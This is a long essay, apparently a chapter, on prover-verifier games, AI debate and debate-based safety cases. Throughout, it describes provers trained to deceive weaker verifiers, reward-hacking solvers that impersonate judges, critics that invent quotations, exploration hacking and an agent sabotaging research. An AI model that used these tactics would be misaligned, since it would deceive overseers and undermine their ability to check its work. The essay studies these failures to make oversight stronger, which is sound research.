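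Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she is right every time. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, however clever she is.

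A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it of every true statement, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. Most definitions allow small error rates, such as the 1 in 1,024 here. Soundness has to hold against every possible prover, including ones that nobody has built.

Soundness would answer part of Yudkowsky's complaint about the airgap. The colour-blind man also relies on a search finding nothing, but he has a proof that a liar can't do better than guess. The proof only covers the game as he imagines it, though, so it fails if a mirror behind him lets his friend watch his hands.

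### Why the verifier has to commit first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* whether neural networks could learn such a protocol. Their prover sees a problem with a yes-or-no answer and sends the verifier one message. The verifier, which is too limited to solve the problem alone, then estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Training rewards the verifier for an accurate estimate and the prover for raising that estimate, even when the correct answer is no.

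The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer, and the prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to yes. If the verifier puts 90% on yes and yes is correct, both have a loss of about 0.11. If no is correct, the prover's loss is still 0.11, but the verifier's is 2.3. The game is not zero-sum, because the two losses are identical when the correct answer is yes, and lowering one raises the other only when it is no.

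Whether the prover and verifier learn an honest protocol depends on which of them commits to a strategy first. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, knowing that a follower will then choose the best reply to it.

Suppose the prover leads and the answer to half the problems is yes. If its messages reveal which problems those are, the verifier will answer no to the rest with near certainty, and the prover's loss on the rest will be very large. If its messages reveal nothing, the verifier can do no better than give yes and no a 50% probability each, and the prover's loss is 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending noise. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after a tactic for spreading disinformation.

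If the verifier moves first, it can commit to accepting only messages that pass a check no false claim can pass. The prover's best reply is then to send a proof whenever one exists, because the verifier accepts nothing else. Anil and colleagues proved that strategies form an equilibrium of this game exactly when they form a complete and sound protocol. The verifier has to commit before it sees the problem. Otherwise it could always give that problem's answer and would never learn to check anything.

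If both networks choose their strategies at the same time, a good protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither network can do better by changing its strategy alone.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that the theorem depends on restrictive assumptions about which strategies the networks can use. Without those assumptions, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. The paper restored the connection by basing both networks' losses on the verifier's worst mistakes instead of its average performance. This objective is hard to train on because it requires finding the worst mistakes first.

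Anil and colleagues also tested their game on small images of red and blue squares. Each image contained a red or blue plus sign, and the prover always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could process only part of the image, so it needed the prover to show it where to look. When there was no blue plus, the trained prover pointed to the patch that most resembled one, and the verifier looked there and rejected the prover's claim.

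The verifier might have reached high accuracy during training just by learning to recognise some telltale feature of this prover's lies. To test this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and trained the prover further, then separately optimised the messages themselves to win acceptance. The verifier still rejected about 99% or more of the false claims. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none of them, because its training had included no deceptive messages and so had not required it to check. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks may have missed some false proofs.

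### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried the idea on language models that solve grade-school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). They wanted the solutions to be legible, meaning easy for a reader to check. When they trained a model only to get the right answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

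The game pairs a large prover with a much smaller verifier, both from the GPT-4 family. The prover is randomly told to play one of two roles, with equal probability. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should write convincing solutions with a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The verifier sees one solution at a time, unlike the judge of a debate between two provers. A program compares every final answer with an answer key, so the researchers know which solutions reach the wrong answer.

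Each round started with a new verifier, which the researchers trained to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. In the first round, these solutions came from the starting model. The researchers then froze the verifier and trained the prover on its scores by reinforcement learning. In the main runs, they stopped this training once the wrong solutions from the sneaky role scored as high as the correct ones from the helpful role. They trained the next verifier on a mix of new and older solutions, balanced between correct and incorrect. The prover also restarted from the same initial model each round, so only the data carried over.

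The researchers calculate the prover's reward from *V*, a solution's verifier score minus the average verifier score for its batch.

| Role | Final answer | Reward if *V* is above zero | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | *V* | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | −*V* | −1 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | *V* | −1 |
| Sneaky | Correct | −*V* | −1 |

This rule puts being convincing ahead of playing the assigned role. In the helpful role, a correct but unconvincing solution earns −1, while a wrong solution with *V* = 0.5 earns −0.5. In theory, the role should come first. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward with that priority, but the verifiers did not become consistently harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly developed different writing styles, which let the verifier recognise the role without checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could still tell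 the roles apart throughout training with that reward, whereas under the rule in the table it did little better than chance by the last round.

Over successive rounds, the helpful role solved more problems, and the sneaky role needed more training to produce convincing wrong solutions. The researchers also tested the verifiers against separate provers trained only to be sneaky or only to be convincing. Verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted all three kinds of attack from the second round on, within a limit of 8,000 training steps. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three until the fifth round.

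Verifiers much smaller than the prover made training unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself.

The sneaky solutions also became more subtle. In one late example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. The solution adds the areas correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three. Every later step follows correctly from that error, and the final answer is $100 per flatmate instead of $75.

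In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements of solutions under the 45-second limit. They judged helpful solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct much more often.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker and comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy fell in later rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this could be due to fatigue rather than better deception.

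### The accuracy cost of legibility

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the figures as about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. Developers who care mainly about accuracy would have a strong reason not to train models this way.

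Kirchner and colleagues thought the legibility tax might be avoidable, because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another turn its work into a readable justification.

In a similar game, Kim and Lee first train a solver for accuracy and then freeze it. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's work in a form the verifier can check, without changing the solver's answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and writes a convincing case for a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones in both translators' work.

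In the version where the verifier commits first, the players are provably in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts all of that translator's correct translations, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution that anyone could write. This equilibrium does not require the solver to be right. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer, and the practical training method penalises the translator if the verifier finds that argument more convincing than average.

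In the experiments, the solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the full system with the translator answered 56.9%. Accuracy barely changed because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, but this comparison is less reliable because their version used different models from OpenAI's and was trained differently in several ways. They also say that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

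They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their examples gives some reason to doubt that people would. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated 126 books for today and then gave the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote essentially the same two steps but gave the answer 126. Readers have to do the addition themselves to tell which answer is right.

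### What an accepted solution is worth

Suppose a verifier accepts 95 of 100 correct solutions and 20 of 100 sneaky ones. In an even mix of the two, about 83% of the solutions it accepts are correct (95 of 115).

The overseers would not run the sneaky role once the system was in use, so this figure would change. Let *c* be the share of the helpful role's solutions that are correct and *f* the share of its mistakes that the verifier accepts. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is then

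0.95*c* / (0.95*c* + *f*(1 − *c*)).

If the helpful role is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 20% of its mistakes, 95% of accepted solutions are correct. But the 20% came from tests on sneaky solutions, and honest mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. They may be easier because they aren't disguised. If the verifier accepts only 5% of them, the share of accepted solutions that are correct rises to 99%. They may be harder because they tend to occur on hard problems, where the verifier may struggle too. If it accepts half of them, the share falls to 88%.

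*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports acceptance rates for pairs of recent models that had not been trained against each other. One model, the prover, answered a question and defended its answer while the other challenged it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder still. The table counts an answer as accepted only if the prover never changed it.

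| Prover and verifier | Questions | Prover's first answers that were correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 76% | 67% | 15% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 54% | 4% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 73% | 37% | 59% |
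| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 19% | 25% | 32% | 15% |

In the last row, the verifier accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. The same pair of models had done well on GPQA Diamond. A verifier's error rates therefore depend on the kind of problem as well as the prover.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to every GPQA Diamond question. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers, or 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. The difference could be due to chance. Haiku accepted more of Sonnet's honest mistakes (15%), probably because these were concentrated on the hardest questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the tests cover two ways of lying and provide little evidence about other provers. Unlike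 the sneaky role in Kirchner and colleagues' work, Sonnet had not been trained to beat its verifier.

More training could make a prover much better at deception. If it raised the acceptance rate for sneaky solutions from 20% to 60%, only 61% of accepted solutions in an even mix would be correct, even though the verifier had not changed. This is why Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only for provers of the same model class as the helpful one, and measure it only against attackers with limited training. The verifier has learned from the deceptive solutions those provers produced, and a larger or differently trained model might produce others.

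For some tasks, people can get a guarantee that holds whatever the prover does. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and an organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each check has at least a 1% chance of hitting a broken requirement, however persuasive the AI is. If the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time, a bad schedule passes a check with probability at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. It takes more than 300 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, so the organiser might prefer to read the whole schedule. Few tasks break down into a complete list of requirements like this.

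### The case for and against the sneaky prover

The sneaky prover is hard to defend under the no-hostile-search reading, because the designers build a search for convincing falsehoods, run it on purpose, and reward it when it succeeds. The immediate target is another model, but the designers hope that what is legible to the verifier will also be legible to people. If they are right, some of what fools the verifier may fool people too, and the pilot study gives weak evidence that it does. Hammond and Adam-Day warn in their ethics statement that training powerful systems to mislead weaker ones could lead to the manipulation of humans. The helpful and sneaky roles also share one set of parameters, so the overseers can't remove the skill by deleting a separate model.

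The sneaky role can be defended on the grounds that its wrong answers are labelled, stay inside training, and help train the next verifier. Anil and colleagues tried cooperative training without this search for wrong answers, and it produced a verifier that would accept any false claim.

A prover can also learn to write convincing wrong solutions without being assigned a sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues ran a version with no roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. By the end of training, fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, because wrong solutions had become the best way to score highly. This resembles ordinary training against a learned reward model, except that in ordinary training developers often have no answer key showing which convincing solutions are wrong.

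The benefits to the overseers are less clear. In the version without roles, verifiers became harder to fool in some respects, but the pilot study found no significant change in how accurately people judged the solutions. Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o-mini to check Python programs with the help of GPT-4o provers, after inserting small bugs into half the programs. Their two best protocols raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. But the verifier trained alone also became much more accurate when they replaced some of the verifier's guesses during training with the true labels. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from weak training of the baseline verifier.

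The defence also depends heavily on the answer key, which exists for grade-school problems but not for the questions people most want help with, those that nobody can yet answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they did not test this. The key also covers only final answers, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct.

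### The four questions for provers and verifiers

In both roles, the prover is trained to produce solutions that the verifier scores highly, but these solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

The overseers want the sneaky search to succeed during training, because its successes show them where the verifier fails. They would object to the same solutions once the system is deployed, because someone might act on them. They would welcome most of what the helpful search finds, except correct answers with faulty reasoning that the verifier misses.

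As long as the overseers have an answer key, they can reliably label the sneaky prover's solutions and use them to train the next verifier. In the last round, the sneaky prover may have found new ways to fool the final verifier, and the overseers can't use those solutions to fix the weakness unless they train another verifier, which no prover will have attacked yet.

Whether safety requires the verifier to win depends on how people use the trained models. A company might use the game only to teach its model to explain itself clearly, and have engineers check the explanations, in which case the verifier's remaining weaknesses would matter much less. But if the company acts on every solution the verifier accepts, it relies on its model never finding a misleading argument that the sneaky prover missed.

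## Debate between AI systems

In a debate, a second model has an incentive to point out mistakes that a verifier reading one solution at a time would have to notice without help. But the judge still has to decide which model to believe, and in the original proposal the judge is a person, so both models learn to persuade a human overseer.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions that people can't answer or check alone. Two debaters each answer the question, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and one network can play both sides. After training, people can use the opening answers without running the debates.

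"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument, rather than listing everything that matters about both places, until neither expects another statement to change the judge's mind. If the first debater switches to Hawaii, it should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

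The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a model trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two programs that could see the whole image argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal a pixel. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the program assigned a wrong digit could choose pixels that misled the judge.

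| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side's wins if the liar can change its claim | Honest side's wins if the liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment helps the honest side because an uncommitted liar can wait and claim whichever wrong digit the revealed pixels resemble. Liars mostly won by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this by letting debaters reveal only bright pixels. Otherwise, an honest debater could have refuted an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright.

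The experiment tests strong play, not whether training produces honest debaters. The researchers decided which program would be honest, and both programs chose their pixels by searching through possible games with full access to the judge.

### What an opponent adds

Suppose a debater supports its answer with 1,024 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check only one. A judge who picks a step at random finds the error about once in a thousand debates.

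An opponent who knows where the error is can lead the judge to it by saying which half of the steps contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. If there are 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) steps, ten choices leave only one, which the judge checks. If the opponent claimed an error where there was none, that step turns out to be correct and the opponent loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the procedure by counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024, with 97 in the lower half of the range and 75 in the upper half. A debater that claims there are 173 must also give a count for each half, and at least one of these counts must be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the debater must divide that count again. After ten halvings, they disagree about a single number, such as 1,007. The judge finds that 1,007 equals 19 × 53 and is not prime, and so rejects the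 claim of 173 without counting the primes.

They also describe the advantage in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who hears from one model can settle questions of the form "is there an argument *x* that passes my check?" With an opponent, the judge can settle whether there is an argument *x* that survives every reply *y*, written

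∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

where *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's verdict. Each further statement adds another layer. With perfect play, a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

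The advantage depends on the opponent's skill. If the opponent picks the correct half with probability *s* in each of ten rounds, the judge reaches the false step with probability *s*<sup>10</sup>.

| Chance of picking the correct half each time | Chance that the judge reaches the error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

An opponent that has to guess is no more useful than a judge who checks a step at random.

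### Errors that nobody can locate

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a serious form of this problem, the obfuscated argument, in debates between people. Both debaters may know that something is wrong with such an argument, but neither can find the error with a feasible amount of work.

Suppose a debater claims that RSA-2048, the number from the red-teaming example, is prime. It divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of these statements is false. But the opponent can't say which one, because that would mean finding a factor. If it guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and the liar will win.

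The judge can't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument in which the opponent suspects an error. Opponents would then claim to suspect errors in correct arguments too. An obfuscated argument and a correct one can look the same to the judge, because in both cases the opponent insists that something is wrong but can't show what.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) discusses two ways around the problem. The first is doubly-efficient debate, which some of the same researchers proposed in 2023. Debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, instead of dividing a hard question into parts that they may be unable to settle. An honest debater can then always win with a feasible amount of computation. The drawback is the length of the argument. A model that submits a large change to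 a program would have to explain why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

The second is their own protocol, prover–estimator debate, which keeps the short path through a long argument but changes the opponent's job:

1. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
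3. The prover chooses one subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides that subclaim further.
4. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover now has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities. Suppose the estimator gives the final claim a 30% chance of being true and the prover challenges this as too low. The prover gains 0.7 if the person judges the claim true and loses 0.3 otherwise. If such claims are true 30% of the time, the prover's average gain is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. If they are true half the time, its average gain is 0.2, which equals the estimator's error (0.5 − 0.3).

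The prover gains very little from an obfuscated argument under these rules. If one of five subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each a 20% chance of being false, and the prover can't reliably pick one for which that estimate is badly wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove soundness and completeness results for the protocol. For soundness, they show that some estimator, using not much more computation than the prover, can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low even if the prover uses obfuscated arguments. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide its argument into only a few subclaims per round.

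"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" includes a completeness result, which shows that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims only slightly affect its conclusion. The paper's example is the claim that most published studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies find it effective, the claim survives even if one study in six turns out to be badly flawed.

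The stability parameter *ρ* is the maximum ratio of the effect on the conclusion to the change in each subclaim. It is 4 in the drug example. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of times the argument is divided.

The guarantee is weak for the 1,024-step argument, in which every step has to be true. When the prover divides the argument in two, *ρ* is 2, because small chances of error in the two halves can add up. After ten divisions, the guaranteed reward is only 1/2,048. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's reward below this level, and the bound on its computation grows with the square of the precision required. Reading all 1,024 steps might well take less computation. The protocol is more promising for arguments with redundant evidence, like the one about the drug.

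If the prover can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in their main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

The theorems concern ideal strategies, which trained models may not find. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in what they describe as the first end-to-end test of the protocol with language models trained by reinforcement learning.

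### When honesty is the winning strategy

Irving and colleagues raised an objection to debate under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" A debater can win with a convincing lie as well as with the truth. When the judge is a person, the only safeguard against such a lie is the other debater's search for a reply.

Supporters of debate argue that honesty wins at equilibrium. Suppose two equally able debaters each choose whether to be honest or lie, and let *w* be the chance that a liar beats an honest opponent. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, so honesty is the better choice only if *w* is less than one half.

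| First debater's choice | Its chance of winning against an honest opponent | Its chance of winning against a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 1 − *w* |
| Lie | *w* | 50% |

Whatever the opponent does, a debater does better by being honest if *w* is 49% and by lying if *w* is 51%. A small change in the judge's ability can therefore reverse the equilibrium.

The value of *w* also varies between questions. Suppose liars win 20% of debates about arithmetic and 60% of debates about statistics, and nine in ten debates are about arithmetic. Liars would then win 24% of debates overall, so the judge would appear reliable. But a debater that can tell the subjects apart would do best by being honest about arithmetic and lying about statistics.

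Debate depends heavily on the judge. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe, and a single line of debate may not be enough to change their minds. They may also misjudge an argument that uses concepts they don't understand. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, and finding out which questions they can't judge reliably. They consider it harmless if a debater admits that it doesn't know, but say that successful lies could be disastrous.

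"AI Safety via Debate" also considers a debater that manipulates the judge into doing something dangerous. It argues that one short sentence is unlikely to do this, so it proposes keeping statements short and letting the other debater win by exposing the attempt. But if the first successful attempt frees a hostile AI, there is no later round to correct the mistake.

Training also has to find the honest equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a possible failure in which both debaters learn to be honest, then gradually forget how to expose lies because neither tells any. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against opponents from earlier stages may help, but it is not guaranteed to.

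Another defence of debate is that neither debater has to lie, because both choose their own answers and can even agree. Many later experiments instead assign one debater the wrong answer, or use a critic that receives a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution. If the solution is correct, such a critic can win only by misleading the judge.

### Debate against a single adviser

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by the researcher Julian Michael, describes a common design. The judge chooses between two answers to a question about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judge has not read the story, but the debaters and advisers have. Debaters can show the judge verified quotations. In consultancy, the experimenters make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time,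 so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right half the time.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about long texts that the debaters could read and the judge could not. They assigned each debater an answer, picked the statements that did best with the judge, and found that debate helped. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton had more mixed results on tasks where the judge could see the same information as the debaters. This difference matters because a quotation gives the judge a fact to check, as a pixel does in the digit game. Debaters who reason better than the judge but have no extra information may have no fact to offer that is as easy to check.

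Both studies selected persuasive statements from models not trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters, assigned them sides in questions about long texts, and reported more accurate judgments. Earlier work that trained debaters had not produced a significant improvement.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) paired strong debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and abstract puzzles. The judges could see all the relevant information. In three of five pairings, they scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, in which the model has no opponent. Debate gave no benefit in the other two. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge recognises correct and incorrect answers.

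Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. According to the paper, the judge's general capability did not predict where debate would help. A post on the same research by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge?*, says that debate beats consultancy once the judge is above a certain level of capability. A judge may need some minimum ability to check claims at all, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, and five pairings are too few to decide between them.

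### What training does to the judge

These comparisons mostly measure how well a judge does against debaters that have had little chance to learn its weaknesses. In training, debaters receive thousands of verdicts and can adapt to what the judge favors.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied debate training with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and a weaker, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model solved competition-style mathematics problems. In the single-player version, the judge read only the solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was one minus the solver's.

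The single player learned to persuade the judge in ways that had little to do with mathematics. It wrote comments in the judge's voice, used authoritative language, and declared problems flawed. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions impersonated another participant, and when training was 60% complete, nearly all did. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The player's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

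A judge's approval can be misleading outside training as well. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against judges that reason before deciding learned to produce adversarial outputs that also scored highly on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark graded by a language model. Overseers who tested the models on such a benchmark could mistake persuasive outputs for good ones.

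With a critic, the solver didn't develop the same tricks, and its accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The table gives the solver's best average accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. On problems without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

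The critic also exploited the judge in early experiments without a word limit, writing longer and longer attacks until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, but a short limit can also keep it from explaining a subtle mistake. They believe that players trained with debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

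Instructions to be honest had little effect. In most runs, the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and warned it against misleading the judge. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because conceding earned it no reward. A critic prompted to argue against the solver ended up behaving the same way.

Kenton and colleagues tested more directly whether the truth is easy to defend. They used an answer key to train a critic to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy. In either case, a model that can recognise the truth may still struggle to convince a weaker judge of it, which counts against the claim that lies are easy to refute.

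They also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply helped the judge and almost restored the solver's accuracy to its level with the stronger judge, although the solver's replies used capital letters and accusations too.

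Another team had a similar experience with Qwen debaters and a smaller Llama judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it called the solution correct in the first and incorrect in the second, when the solver could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy kept rising.

Training can improve a solver even when the judge is often wrong, because training responds to differences in reward. If a judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it makes many mistakes, but a correct solution is still three times as likely to be accepted. Overseers who want only the solver's answers may therefore tolerate a critic that often lies, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

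Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 criticisms of each solution. A weaker model acted as the judge and scored every pair of solution and criticism. On programming and formal-proof problems, choosing the solution the judge scored highest reduced accuracy, and adding a critic counteracted this. But choosing the most damaging criticism instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference to accuracy.

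Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the two players must learn together. Whether a frozen critic helps may depend on how long the solver has to adapt. A solver choosing among a few dozen attempts may never find a trick that beats a fixed critic, but one that trains for many steps has more time to find it, like a generator training against a frozen discriminator. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that a stronger critic may become useful only once the solver starts exploiting the ordinary one.

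### A safety case based on debate

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate. Most of the team worked at the UK's AI Security Institute.

"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" describes an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends out a report. The developers then reset the data centre. They continue to use debates to evaluate the agent's actions and train it while it is in use.

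The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers in nearly all cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low once the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

To support the first claim, the developer has to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The developer could test for this by freezing one debater and training its opponent further, to see whether the opponent finds strong replies it had been avoiding. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees against exploration hacking.

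The second claim holds only if the problem of obfuscated arguments is solved and judges make no large systematic errors. Prover–estimator debate might solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, but a prover could still mislead in other ways. For example, it could use the same word in different senses in two subclaims, so that each is true but together they don't support the conclusion. A person who sees only one of the subclaims at the end of the debate would not notice.

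The third and fourth claims limit the method to settings where a few mistakes are tolerable. An agent with a 1% error rate takes ten bad actions on average in every 1,000. This might be acceptable if sabotage required 50 bad actions, but not if it required five. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and sabotages every step of the hundredth has the same average error rate, so the developer also needs evidence that errors don't cluster in one run.

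Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, while AI developers tend to use one to justify a system they have already built. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it includes continued training, but it still starts with a finished method and sets out what would make it acceptable.

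### Applying the four questions to debate

Each debater searches for statements that make the judge decide in its favour. These may be clear explanations, valid criticisms of the other side's argument, or convincing lies. A critic that must always argue against a solution searches for attacks even when the solution is correct.

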